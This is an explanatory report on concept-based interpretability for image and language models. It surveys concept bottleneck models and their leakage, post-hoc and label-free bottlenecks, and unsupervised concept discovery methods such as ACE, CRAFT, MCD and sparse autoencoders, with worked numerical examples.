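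After all ten concepts were corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, presumably because its head had learned from true concept values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse after corrections than before. Replacing the x-ray model's head with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Accuracy on classes and concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections will reduce error.

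Correcting the bird models is more awkward because, in the sequential and joint versions, the head receives each concept as a logit, and a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several such groups to get a large gain. They call these results optimistic because they simulated people who never misidentify an attribute.

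An intervention changes a number in the model and shows how the model responds, but not what would happen to the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, although reducing the patient's swelling would leave the arthritis unchanged.

### One score, three classes

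A concept score can carry information about the class beyond what the concept means. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish a grebe, an albatross and a swan by a single concept, "white neck", which all three birds have. An honest score tells the head nothing about which bird it is. But suppose the concept predictor gives grebes 0.6, albatrosses 0.7 and swans 0.8, and the head computes these logits from the score s:

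grebe: 0    albatross: 100s − 65    swan: 200s − 140

| Bird | Score for "white neck" | Rounded to yes or no | Logits for grebe, albatross and swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe | 0.6 | yes | 0, −5, −20 |
| Albatross | 0.7 | yes | 0, 5, 0 |
| Swan | 0.8 | yes | 0, 15, 20 |

The model names all three birds correctly. Its concept accuracy is also perfect, because every bird has a white neck and every score rounds to "yes". A user who reads the explanation would wrongly conclude that a white neck distinguishes the birds from one another.

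Joint training favors this leakage. The calculation here uses the usual logarithmic loss and λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds. If every bird gets the correct score of 1, the concept loss is zero, but the head cannot distinguish the three classes, so the class loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. The leaking scores have an average concept loss of 0.36, which is 0.004 after multiplying by λ, and a class loss of about 0.01. Leakage therefore reduces the total loss from 1.10 to less than 0.02.

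Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user sees the grebe's score of 0.6 and correctly raises it to 1, the logits become 0, 35 and 60, and the model switches from the right answer to "swan".

Leakage can also occur through the relative sizes of concept scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model that gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and does the opposite for dogs. Both animals have both features, but the head can still distinguish them by which score is higher.

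### Leakage in trained models

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested the knee x-ray models for leakage by cutting the list of ten concepts down to one. It compared each jointly trained one-concept model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from only 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so removing nine of them made little difference. Because the joint models' estimates of a concept were more useful for prediction than its true value, those estimates must have carried other information.

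The independently trained models did not show this pattern. Their errors ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the predictor with true values. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew attribution maps for single concept scores in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. This is weaker evidence than the one-concept test because such maps are often misleading, and they concede that existing attribution methods may be unsuited to the task.

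Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the concept predictor is trained without class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a concept predictor on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing all fours and fives from the data. The true label for both concepts was therefore always "no", which could not help the head tell odd digits from even ones. The head still did so with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

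A concept's probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A handwritten 9 may get a higher score for "four" than a 2 does because it looks more like a 4, although both scores are low. The scores therefore preserve some of the data's structure, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains geometrically as the result of projecting the data onto a few directions.

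Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing from the list. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, each input was seven values computed from three independent numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two of those numbers were positive. They trained a joint model with concepts for only two of the numbers. Someone who knows only the signs of two numbers can answer with certainty if the signs agree and must guess if they differ. This gives an AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also carried information about the missing number.

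Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit often failed to capture that concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones instead. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which makes the concept units uncorrelated. One unit could still carry information about another's concept, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

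These results matter for learning about the world from such a model. Even if the predicted probability of "increased tremor" is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, tremor itself may not be, because the probability may contain other information about the patient.

### Yes-or-no scores and side channels

The obvious remedy is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before passing it to the head. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and the unrounded scores soft concepts. In the white-neck example, the head would then receive the same value for all three birds. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes hard concepts as preventing leakage but lowering accuracy.

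Rounding is less effective at preventing leakage when there are many concepts. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more of the digit data's structure than one might expect. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes an information-theoretic measure of leakage and also describes leakage with binary concepts as weaker but still present.

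Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard models to two causes. One is a list of concepts that does not contain everything relevant to the class. For this they add a side channel, a small set of extra yes-or-no units without names, which the model fills with whatever helps it predict the class. A user who wants an explanation entirely in named concepts can switch the side channel off by averaging over the values it is likely to have, given those concepts. The difference also shows how much is missing from the list. They define

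completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I(y; c) is the information that the concepts c give about the class y, and I(y; c, x) is the information that the concepts and the picture x give together. A value of 1 means that the named concepts contain everything in the picture that helps predict the class.

The other cause is that a standard concept predictor treats each concept separately. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5 to fur and 0.5 to scales, drawing the two answers separately produces an animal with both a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict concepts one after another, taking the earlier answers into account. With both changes, their hard models matched the accuracy of soft ones and responded better to corrections.

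Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel of unnamed units may also carry information about a named concept, in which case changing that concept's score doesn't change all the information the model holds about it. A user who sets "fur" to "no" cannot be sure that the unnamed units don't still indicate fur.

### A penalty on everything else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traced leakage to the training loss. The loss requires that the concept can be recovered from its score, but not that the score excludes other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the loss.

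They measured how much other information the scores contain. One of their datasets, MPI3D, consists of pictures of objects in different positions, and the task was to name the object's shape. They left the object's horizontal and vertical positions off the list of concepts, then trained small networks to recover them from the scores. After allowing for what the named concepts reveal, a standard bottleneck model's scores accounted for 28 per cent of the uncertainty about the horizontal position, compared with 35 per cent for an ordinary network. The bottleneck model's scores also contained some information about the vertical position, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

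Their remedy adds a third term to the joint loss. For each concept, it penalises the squared difference between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the white-neck example, this would pull the scores of all three birds towards the same value. A number γ sets the penalty's strength. The table compares a standard bottleneck model with one trained using the strongest penalty they tried.

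| Measure | Standard bottleneck | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D: share of uncertainty about the omitted task-related factor that the scores remove | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D: correct shapes | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Birds: average share of uncertainty about omitted attributes that the scores remove | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Birds: correct species | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Birds: correct concepts | 96.3% | 95.8% |

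On MPI3D the named concepts predicted the shape poorly, so most of the standard model's near-perfect accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the drop to 24.9 per cent is not a defect of the penalty. Two other models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts each reached an accuracy of 24.2 per cent, which supports this argument. On the birds the penalty lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, but it removed only about a third of the leakage.

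The penalty also made corrections more reliable. On datasets of small object photographs and of birds, correcting many concepts could increase a standard bottleneck model's error. Models with a low or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections. On an animal dataset where all the models leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for every model, as expected if leakage makes corrections less reliable.

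*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes task leakage, in which extra information from the picture helps predict the class, from concept leakage, in which one concept's score contains information about another concept. It treats task leakage as useful if developers control it and the list of concepts is incomplete, but concept leakage as always undesirable. This distinction makes sense when users mainly want accurate labels. For someone who reads the scores as an explanation, however, task leakage through a named score is as misleading as concept leakage. A separate side channel at least keeps the extra information apart from the named scores.

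### Bottlenecks without concept labels

All these models need pictures with concept labels, which are expensive. A post-hoc bottleneck starts from an existing network and keeps it unchanged. A developer computes a vector for each concept from a separate probe dataset, such as Broden. About 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it are enough for each vector, according to *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025). The developer then projects the network's activation onto each vector to get concept scores, and trains a new head, usually a single linear layer, to predict the class from those scores.

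A label-free bottleneck does not need a probe dataset either. A language model such as GPT-3 generates concepts for each class, and another model labels the training pictures. The original version labels them with CLIP, which converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The similarity between a picture and the phrase "yellow belly" serves as the label for that concept. VLG-CBM, a later version, uses Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects in a picture that match a phrase. The concept counts as present if a box has high enough confidence. A third approach is to ask a vision-language model whether the concept is in the picture and use the probability of "yes" as the label.

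Each shortcut replaces a person's judgement with an estimate, so the scores need checking. Aysel and colleagues audited post-hoc bottlenecks on the CUB photographs. For each picture, they ranked the concepts by score times weight and checked whether the top ones were among the attributes marked as present. Often, even the most important concepts were absent. When a concept was present, the map of its score often covered the whole bird or marked the wrong part.

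The check for presence may sometimes be too strict. Multiplying a negative score by a negative weight can also give a large positive product, so a concept can rank high because its absence supports the class, as the lack of a hooked beak supports "western grebe". But this cannot explain maps that mark the wrong part of the bird. Aysel and colleagues suggest that one cause is the natural correlation between concepts.

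Mollapour and colleagues propose a more direct audit, in which they alter regions of an image and record how much each concept score changes. On retinal photographs, the results varied between concepts and between the two programs that produced the scores. They did not test a trained bottleneck, but the procedure could be applied to one.

### Why random concepts keep the accuracy

Developers have often judged post-hoc bottlenecks by how accurately they predict the class. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this accuracy is almost no guide to whether the scores match the true concepts. They call this match "faithfulness", which is concept validity in this report's terms.

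They replaced the concept vectors with random directions and trained only the head. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with real concepts from Broden, from a database of common-sense knowledge, or from GPT-3.5 were only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. Results were similar on the CUB bird dataset and two others.

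A network with two activations, a₁ and a₂, shows how this is possible. Suppose the logit for a class is 2a₁ + a₂, and the bottleneck has two arbitrary scores:

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂    s₂ = 3a₁ − a₂

Solving these equations gives a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7. The original logit therefore equals (5s₁ + 3s₂)/7. A linear head with weights 5/7 and 3/7 reproduces it exactly, whatever the developer names the scores. If the developer calls them "red eye" and "white neck", the explanation will list two familiar concepts with precise weights, and the classifier will be as accurate as before.

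Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they seem to vary along far fewer independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random scores are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly. For curved surfaces, they cite a theorem that random projections approximately preserve the distances between points. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to m, but only logarithmically with the number of activations. A bottleneck can therefore be narrow compared with the layer before it and still preserve nearly all of that layer's information.

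They confirmed this by training a linear decoder to rebuild the original activations from the random scores, and the decoder's error fell steadily as they added scores. Good class accuracy is therefore no evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean anything, though it does not show that they are meaningless.

### Different pictures and consistent mistakes

Schmalwasser and colleagues then looked for reasons that trained concept scores fail to match the concepts. The first reason applies to concept vectors from a separate probe dataset. "Striped" means the same on a shirt as on a bird, but the two produce different activations, so a boundary that separates striped shirts from plain ones may be in the wrong place for birds. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the pictures that leaves the meaning of the label the same.

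A result from the theory of learning limits the damage:

error on the task's pictures ≤ error on the probe pictures + ½ × divergence + two further terms

One of the further terms shrinks as the number of pictures grows, and the other is small if a single rule can recognise the concept in both sets. The divergence measures how different the two sets are. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to tell from the activations which set a picture belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess is wrong half the time, which gives a divergence of 0, and one that is always right gives 2.

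A developer can compute the estimate without concept labels for the task's pictures, and so can do it before relying on a probe dataset. The estimate's correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was over 0.9 on synthetic pictures, and over 0.85 when Schmalwasser and colleagues moved concepts between Broden and CUB. It could help developers choose between probe datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already shown that this choice matters when they got conflicting explanations from ADE20k and Pascal.

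Bottlenecks that rely on another model's labels have a different weakness. The labels contain mistakes, but Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that mistakes alone need not harm the concept scores. For a linear concept predictor, the condition is

E[δₖ(x) × aⱼ(x)] = 0 for every concept k and activation j

where δₖ(x) is the labeller's error for concept k on picture x, aⱼ(x) is one of the network's activations, and E is the average over pictures. If the errors are unrelated to what the network responds to, they cancel out in training. If the labeller reports a boat whenever it sees water, its errors occur on pictures where the network's units for water are active. The concept predictor then learns to score water under the name "boat", and more training pictures will not help.

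### A head that follows the correct rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured these effects on Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The underlying network learned from pictures with several objects, and the bottleneck then had to classify pictures with one object. For every bottleneck, they compared the usual trained head with a head that applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The correct rule should work if the scores track the concepts. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 3 per cent (1 in 36).

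| Source of the concept labels | Correct concepts in the task's pictures | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of pictures as the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different pictures such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
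| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision-language labeller | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head had almost perfect accuracy in every row, including the one where the correct rule was barely better than guessing. A developer who looked only at class accuracy would have no reason to prefer one of these bottlenecks over another. In the row with random errors, the concept scores were nearly all correct even though a quarter of the labels were wrong, which agrees with the theory.

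Concept accuracy is also an imperfect guide. Grounding DINO's bottleneck got 85 per cent of the concepts right but failed almost completely under the correct rule. It often missed concepts that were present, but each object has only a few of the listed concepts, so a model that nearly always predicts "absent" can still be right most of the time. In the second row, the correct rule worked even though only 70 per cent of the concepts were right. The concept vectors pointed almost exactly in the true directions, so probably only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was misplaced.

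Grounding DINO's 4 per cent should not be taken as an estimate for photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failures to the difference between geometric shapes on a white background and the natural pictures it was trained on. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. A labeller of this kind may do much better on birds, though the audit by Aysel and colleagues shows that post-hoc bottlenecks can fail on birds too. A fixed rule is also a demanding test, because it may fail when a score is merely too high by a constant amount, which a trained head can legitimately adjust for.

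Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO ranks best on Elements, with an average correlation of 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet its bottleneck did by far the worst under the correct rule. The differences in correlation are small, and according to the theory the size of the errors also matters, so correlation alone is not enough to choose a labeller. Measuring either quantity requires true concept labels for at least a sample of pictures.

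Correcting the concept scores does not stop leakage. In the first row, where every concept was right, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the trained head still used information beyond the concepts. The head with the correct rule cannot do this, but it can still receive scores that don't match the concepts they are named for, so a developer has to check for both faults.

### The case for bottlenecks

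Defenders of concept bottleneck models can point out that the model uses its concept scores to make the decision, whereas a TCAV score can be high for a concept that the network ignores. In a bottleneck without a side channel, the head receives only the concept scores. A score can still measure something other than the concept it is named after, but someone can check for this by comparing the score with the images.

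Using concepts can also make a model more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues cut out the CUB birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared with one type of scene in training and another in the test. The standard network misidentified 63 per cent of the test birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent, which is still high. Several species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less closely tied to any of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts to have this effect.

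Leakage can indicate problems with the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues note that if soft scores predict the class much better than hard ones, the list may be incomplete or poorly defined. Experts can then add a missing concept or divide one that is too broad. Random directions that do as well as the named concepts are a similar warning sign.

The repairs add the least work and lose the least accuracy where experts already describe the problem in agreed terms. Radiologists grade arthritis partly by bone spurs and joint space, so a doctor already reading an x-ray can record those features with little extra work. With all ten concepts, an independently trained model was as accurate on the x-rays as a standard network. On the birds, independent training raised the error from 17.5 to 24.0 per cent, and someone had to label the attributes of thousands of photographs. Where the available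 concepts don't provide such terms, as with the shapes in MPI3D, a bottleneck that blocks leakage may be too inaccurate to use.

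## Finding concepts without labels

A list of concepts written by people can leave out something the network relies on. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took the concepts from an ImageNet classifier's activations instead. For the class "basketball", the concept with the highest TCAV score was the players' jerseys, not the ball. A person listing concepts could easily have forgotten jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

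Methods that discover concepts without labels avoid this problem, but they return groups of images or directions in activation space, which a person still has to interpret.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), explains one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in these steps:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from patches of texture to whole objects.
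2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture, fill the space around it with grey, and record the network's activation at a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centres and moves the centres until they settle. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that have very few segments or that come from only one or a few pictures.
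5. Use each remaining cluster as the examples of one concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

The 50 pictures yield 7,250 segments, and at most 1,000 of them remain after the third step. The fourth step removes clusters such as the grass in a single photograph of a police van. Asphalt stays because it appears in almost every police van photograph, but judging by its TCAV score, it mattered little for the class.

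The clusters look coherent to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out among six segments 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts. But ACE can split what a person would call one concept. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them.

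The second step is a weak point because stretching a segment distorts its shape and the grey surround may affect the activation. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) add in *CRAFT* that each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a segment that is both red and round must count as an example of one or the other.

### Enough concepts to recover the label

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain little of what a classifier does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much a whole set of concepts accounts for. They call this completeness, in a different sense from the completeness of attribution scores:

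completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

To measure the accuracy of predictions from the concept scores, a small network is trained to turn the scores back into an activation, which is then fed into the remaining layers of the original classifier. If the original classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, and predictions from the concept scores are right 74 per cent of the time, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

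A concept can be necessary even if it is useless on its own. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two shapes is present, and each shape appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Knowing whether one shape is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each concept has a completeness of 0 alone, but the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV may miss such concepts because adding the first shape raises the output in some pictures and lowers it in others.

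Yeh and colleagues search for concept vectors that maximise the probability of the correct class. The objective also has a term that rewards vectors close to a group of similar image patches, and another that penalises vectors that resemble one another. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the completeness among the concepts. This step, called ConceptSHAP, works like SHAP for pixels, except that the players are concepts and the quantity divided is completeness. In the example with two shapes, each concept gets 0.5.

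They tested the search on artificial pictures with 15 possible shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Participants looked at the patches closest to each discovered vector and named the shape those patches shared. Participants using this method identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.0 for ACE and about 3.8 for plain k-means. Only eight people judged each method, and separate shapes are easier to isolate than the parts of an animal.

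The search covers all classes at once, so classes can share concepts. In a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal, one vector corresponded to patches of grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

### Splitting an activation into parts

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) allows a picture to contain several concepts in different amounts. Fel, Picard and colleagues start with all the pictures that the network gives a certain label, including those it mislabels, because they want to explain the network rather than the class. They cut rectangular crops from these pictures and enlarge them to full size. The crops need no grey filling, and modern classifiers have usually seen crops in training.

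The activations of n crops form a table A with one row per crop and one column for each of the p numbers in the layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it by a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

W holds one direction for each of r concepts (25 in the experiments), and U shows how much of each concept every crop contains. An algorithm alternates between updating U and W to reduce the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction from U and W. Because U and W have no negative entries, the method can only build an activation by adding parts together, without one cancelling another. For a new picture, the program keeps W fixed and solves for the picture's row of U.

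Some of the resulting concepts are hard to understand, partly because late layers merge different features of a class to separate it from other classes. CRAFT can repeat the procedure on a single concept of this kind. It takes the 10 per cent of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the features may still be distinct.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

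Tᵢ = E[variance of Y when only factor i varies] / total variance of Y

where E is the average over the values of the other factors. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random factors, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = m₁ × m₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each index includes the whole effect of the two concepts acting together. Unlike TCAV's derivatives, the index covers large changes to a concept, such as removing it.

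### Concepts with more than one direction

ACE and CRAFT represent each concept by a single direction, but a network might need several to represent, say, the front of a car from different angles. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) let a concept be a plane or a larger flat subspace. They collect the activations at many positions in many pictures and try to write each one as a combination of a few others. They group activations that can be built from one another into clusters, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which each cluster varies most.

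The remainder is the part of an activation that the concepts do not cover, and it is orthogonal to all of them. In the last layer before the logits, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 3), the weights for the class are (1, 1, −0.5), and one concept spans the first two dimensions. The concept contributes 2 + 1 = 3 and the remainder contributes −1.5, so the logit is 1.5 plus the constant.

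The exact sum is less reassuring than it seems, since it would hold for randomly chosen subspaces too. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also report how much of the weights the concepts cover:

coverage = 1 − (squared length of the weights in the remainder) / (squared length of all the weights)

In the example this is 1 − 0.25/2.25, or about 0.89. In their own experiments they added concepts until coverage reached 0.5.

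MCD's regions are blocky because it works on the coarse grid of a late layer. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept MCD's arithmetic but took the regions from Segment Anything, a program that outlines the objects and parts in a picture. Their version, HU-MCD, also avoids grey filling by passing the outline through the network along with the picture and, after the first layer, dropping activations that depend only on pixels outside the outline. For the class "tailed frog", one of the concepts it found was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs.

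Segment Anything learned from outlines people drew. HU-MCD's concepts therefore tend to follow what people regard as an object or a part, even though nobody lists the concepts in advance. If a network relied on the edge between an animal and the grass, HU-MCD might find no concept for that edge.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, studied such autoencoders on large image models. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of non-negative coefficients z, and the decoder multiplies them by a table of directions D, called the dictionary:

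z = σ(aW + b)    â = zD

Here W and b are learned constants, and σ is a simple function that sets some values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the coefficients in z)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes every active direction, so most coefficients end up at zero, and a larger λ makes z sparser. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients.

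Sparse autoencoders, k-means, PCA and non-negative factorisation all try to rebuild activations from a dictionary. They differ in the restrictions they impose.

| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each activation uses exactly one concept | A picture cannot be a mixture |
| PCA | Directions are at right angles | Smallest error, but overlooks what every picture shares |
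| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative amounts or directions | Concepts add up like parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few coefficients are active | Can use a very large dictionary |

PCA can miss important concepts because it looks for variation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that it may treat a dog's head as unimportant for the class "dog" if every picture shows one. Sparse autoencoders train in batches with the usual tools of deep learning, so they can handle far more data than the older methods. On four large image models, they also reconstructed activations more accurately than versions of non-negative factorisation with the same number of active concepts.

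### Two dictionaries for the same data

A method can rebuild a layer's activations accurately without finding the concepts the network uses. Suppose a layer has two units and three pictures produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two different dictionaries rebuild all three exactly, without negative numbers.

| Activation | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
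| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

If the first unit responds to red and the second to round shapes, the first dictionary describes the second picture as two parts red and one part round, while the second dictionary describes it as a single concept, "red and somewhat round". The rest of the network receives the same activation either way, so its output cannot show which description is right.

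Training a sparse autoencoder would favour the second dictionary, which needs four non-zero amounts where the first needs six. Its penalty is also lower when all directions are scaled to length 1, about 6.0λ compared with 8λ. But this result comes from the researchers' choice of loss function, and the network may well process red and round separately.

More varied pictures can sometimes show which dictionary is right. An activation of (1, 0), from something red but not round, would rule out the second dictionary, because rebuilding that activation would take a negative amount of (1, 2). In a layer with hundreds of units, though, it is hard to know when the pictures are varied enough.

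### Different runs, different concepts

Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured how much the dictionary changes between training runs of the same autoencoder. They paired the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, then averaged the cosine similarity. For a TopK autoencoder on the image model DINOv2, the average was only about 0.5, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the next run, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58.

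They take the average to mean that roughly half of the concepts stay and the other half are new. The average would be the same if every direction turned by 60 degrees. In either case, a user who writes a report about the tenth concept may not find it again after retraining.

Older methods are more stable than autoencoders. Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same pictures and measured how much the concepts differed, with 0 meaning no change. The differences were 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 to 0.17 for non-negative factorisation and 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 0.5 for autoencoders, because they come from a different measure and much smaller dictionaries. Fel, Picard and colleagues also saw little variation between runs of CRAFT, but warn that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique.

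The archetypal autoencoder reduces the instability by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. In the example with two units, these averages fill the triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which excludes the dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only two points in the triangle that can rebuild all three activations without negative amounts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so every successful run finds them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report that this restriction makes autoencoders about as stable as the older methods, and that a slightly looser version rebuilds activations as well as standard autoencoders do.

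A stable dictionary can still be the wrong one. In the example, the restriction would exclude "red" and "round" on every run, even if the network used those features.

### Concepts in an untrained network

Another check is to run the method on an untrained network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with attribution maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They scored the resulting directions with a common automatic procedure, in which a language model describes what activates a direction and the score measures how well the description predicts further activations. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about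 equally accurately.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the information in its input. If a word always produces a similar activation, an autoencoder can assign that word a direction. A description of that direction will be accurate about the text but show nothing about what the network learned in training.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained language model with a copy that had random weights. The trained model's autoencoders did much better on most tests that use labelled data, especially those that look for a few directions matching a known category. The random model scored higher on the one that measures whether switching off the directions for one category leaves the others intact. Without an autoencoder, simple classifiers on the activations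 reached 84 per cent accuracy for the random model and 94 per cent for the trained one.

Both studies concern language models, so the size of the effect may differ for images. However, the comparison is easy to repeat on an image classifier. A discovered concept that also appears in a randomized copy of the classifier is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned.

### Who names a concept

A cluster or direction found without labels has no name, so usually a person looks at the pictures in which the concept is strongest and says what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's clusters in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Those names lead to different predictions about a picture of someone seen from behind.

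Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 participants which concepts they recognised and what they would call them. The researchers then compared the names using a program that scores how similar two words are in meaning.

| Method | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of names for the same concept | Similarity of names for different concepts of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
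| MCD | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ACE | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |

For MCD, two people's names for the same concept were hardly more alike than names for different concepts. Even Vielhaben and colleagues suggested overlapping names for two concepts in a police van, "windows/livery" and "livery". HU-MCD did better, but people still did not recognise a third of its concepts.

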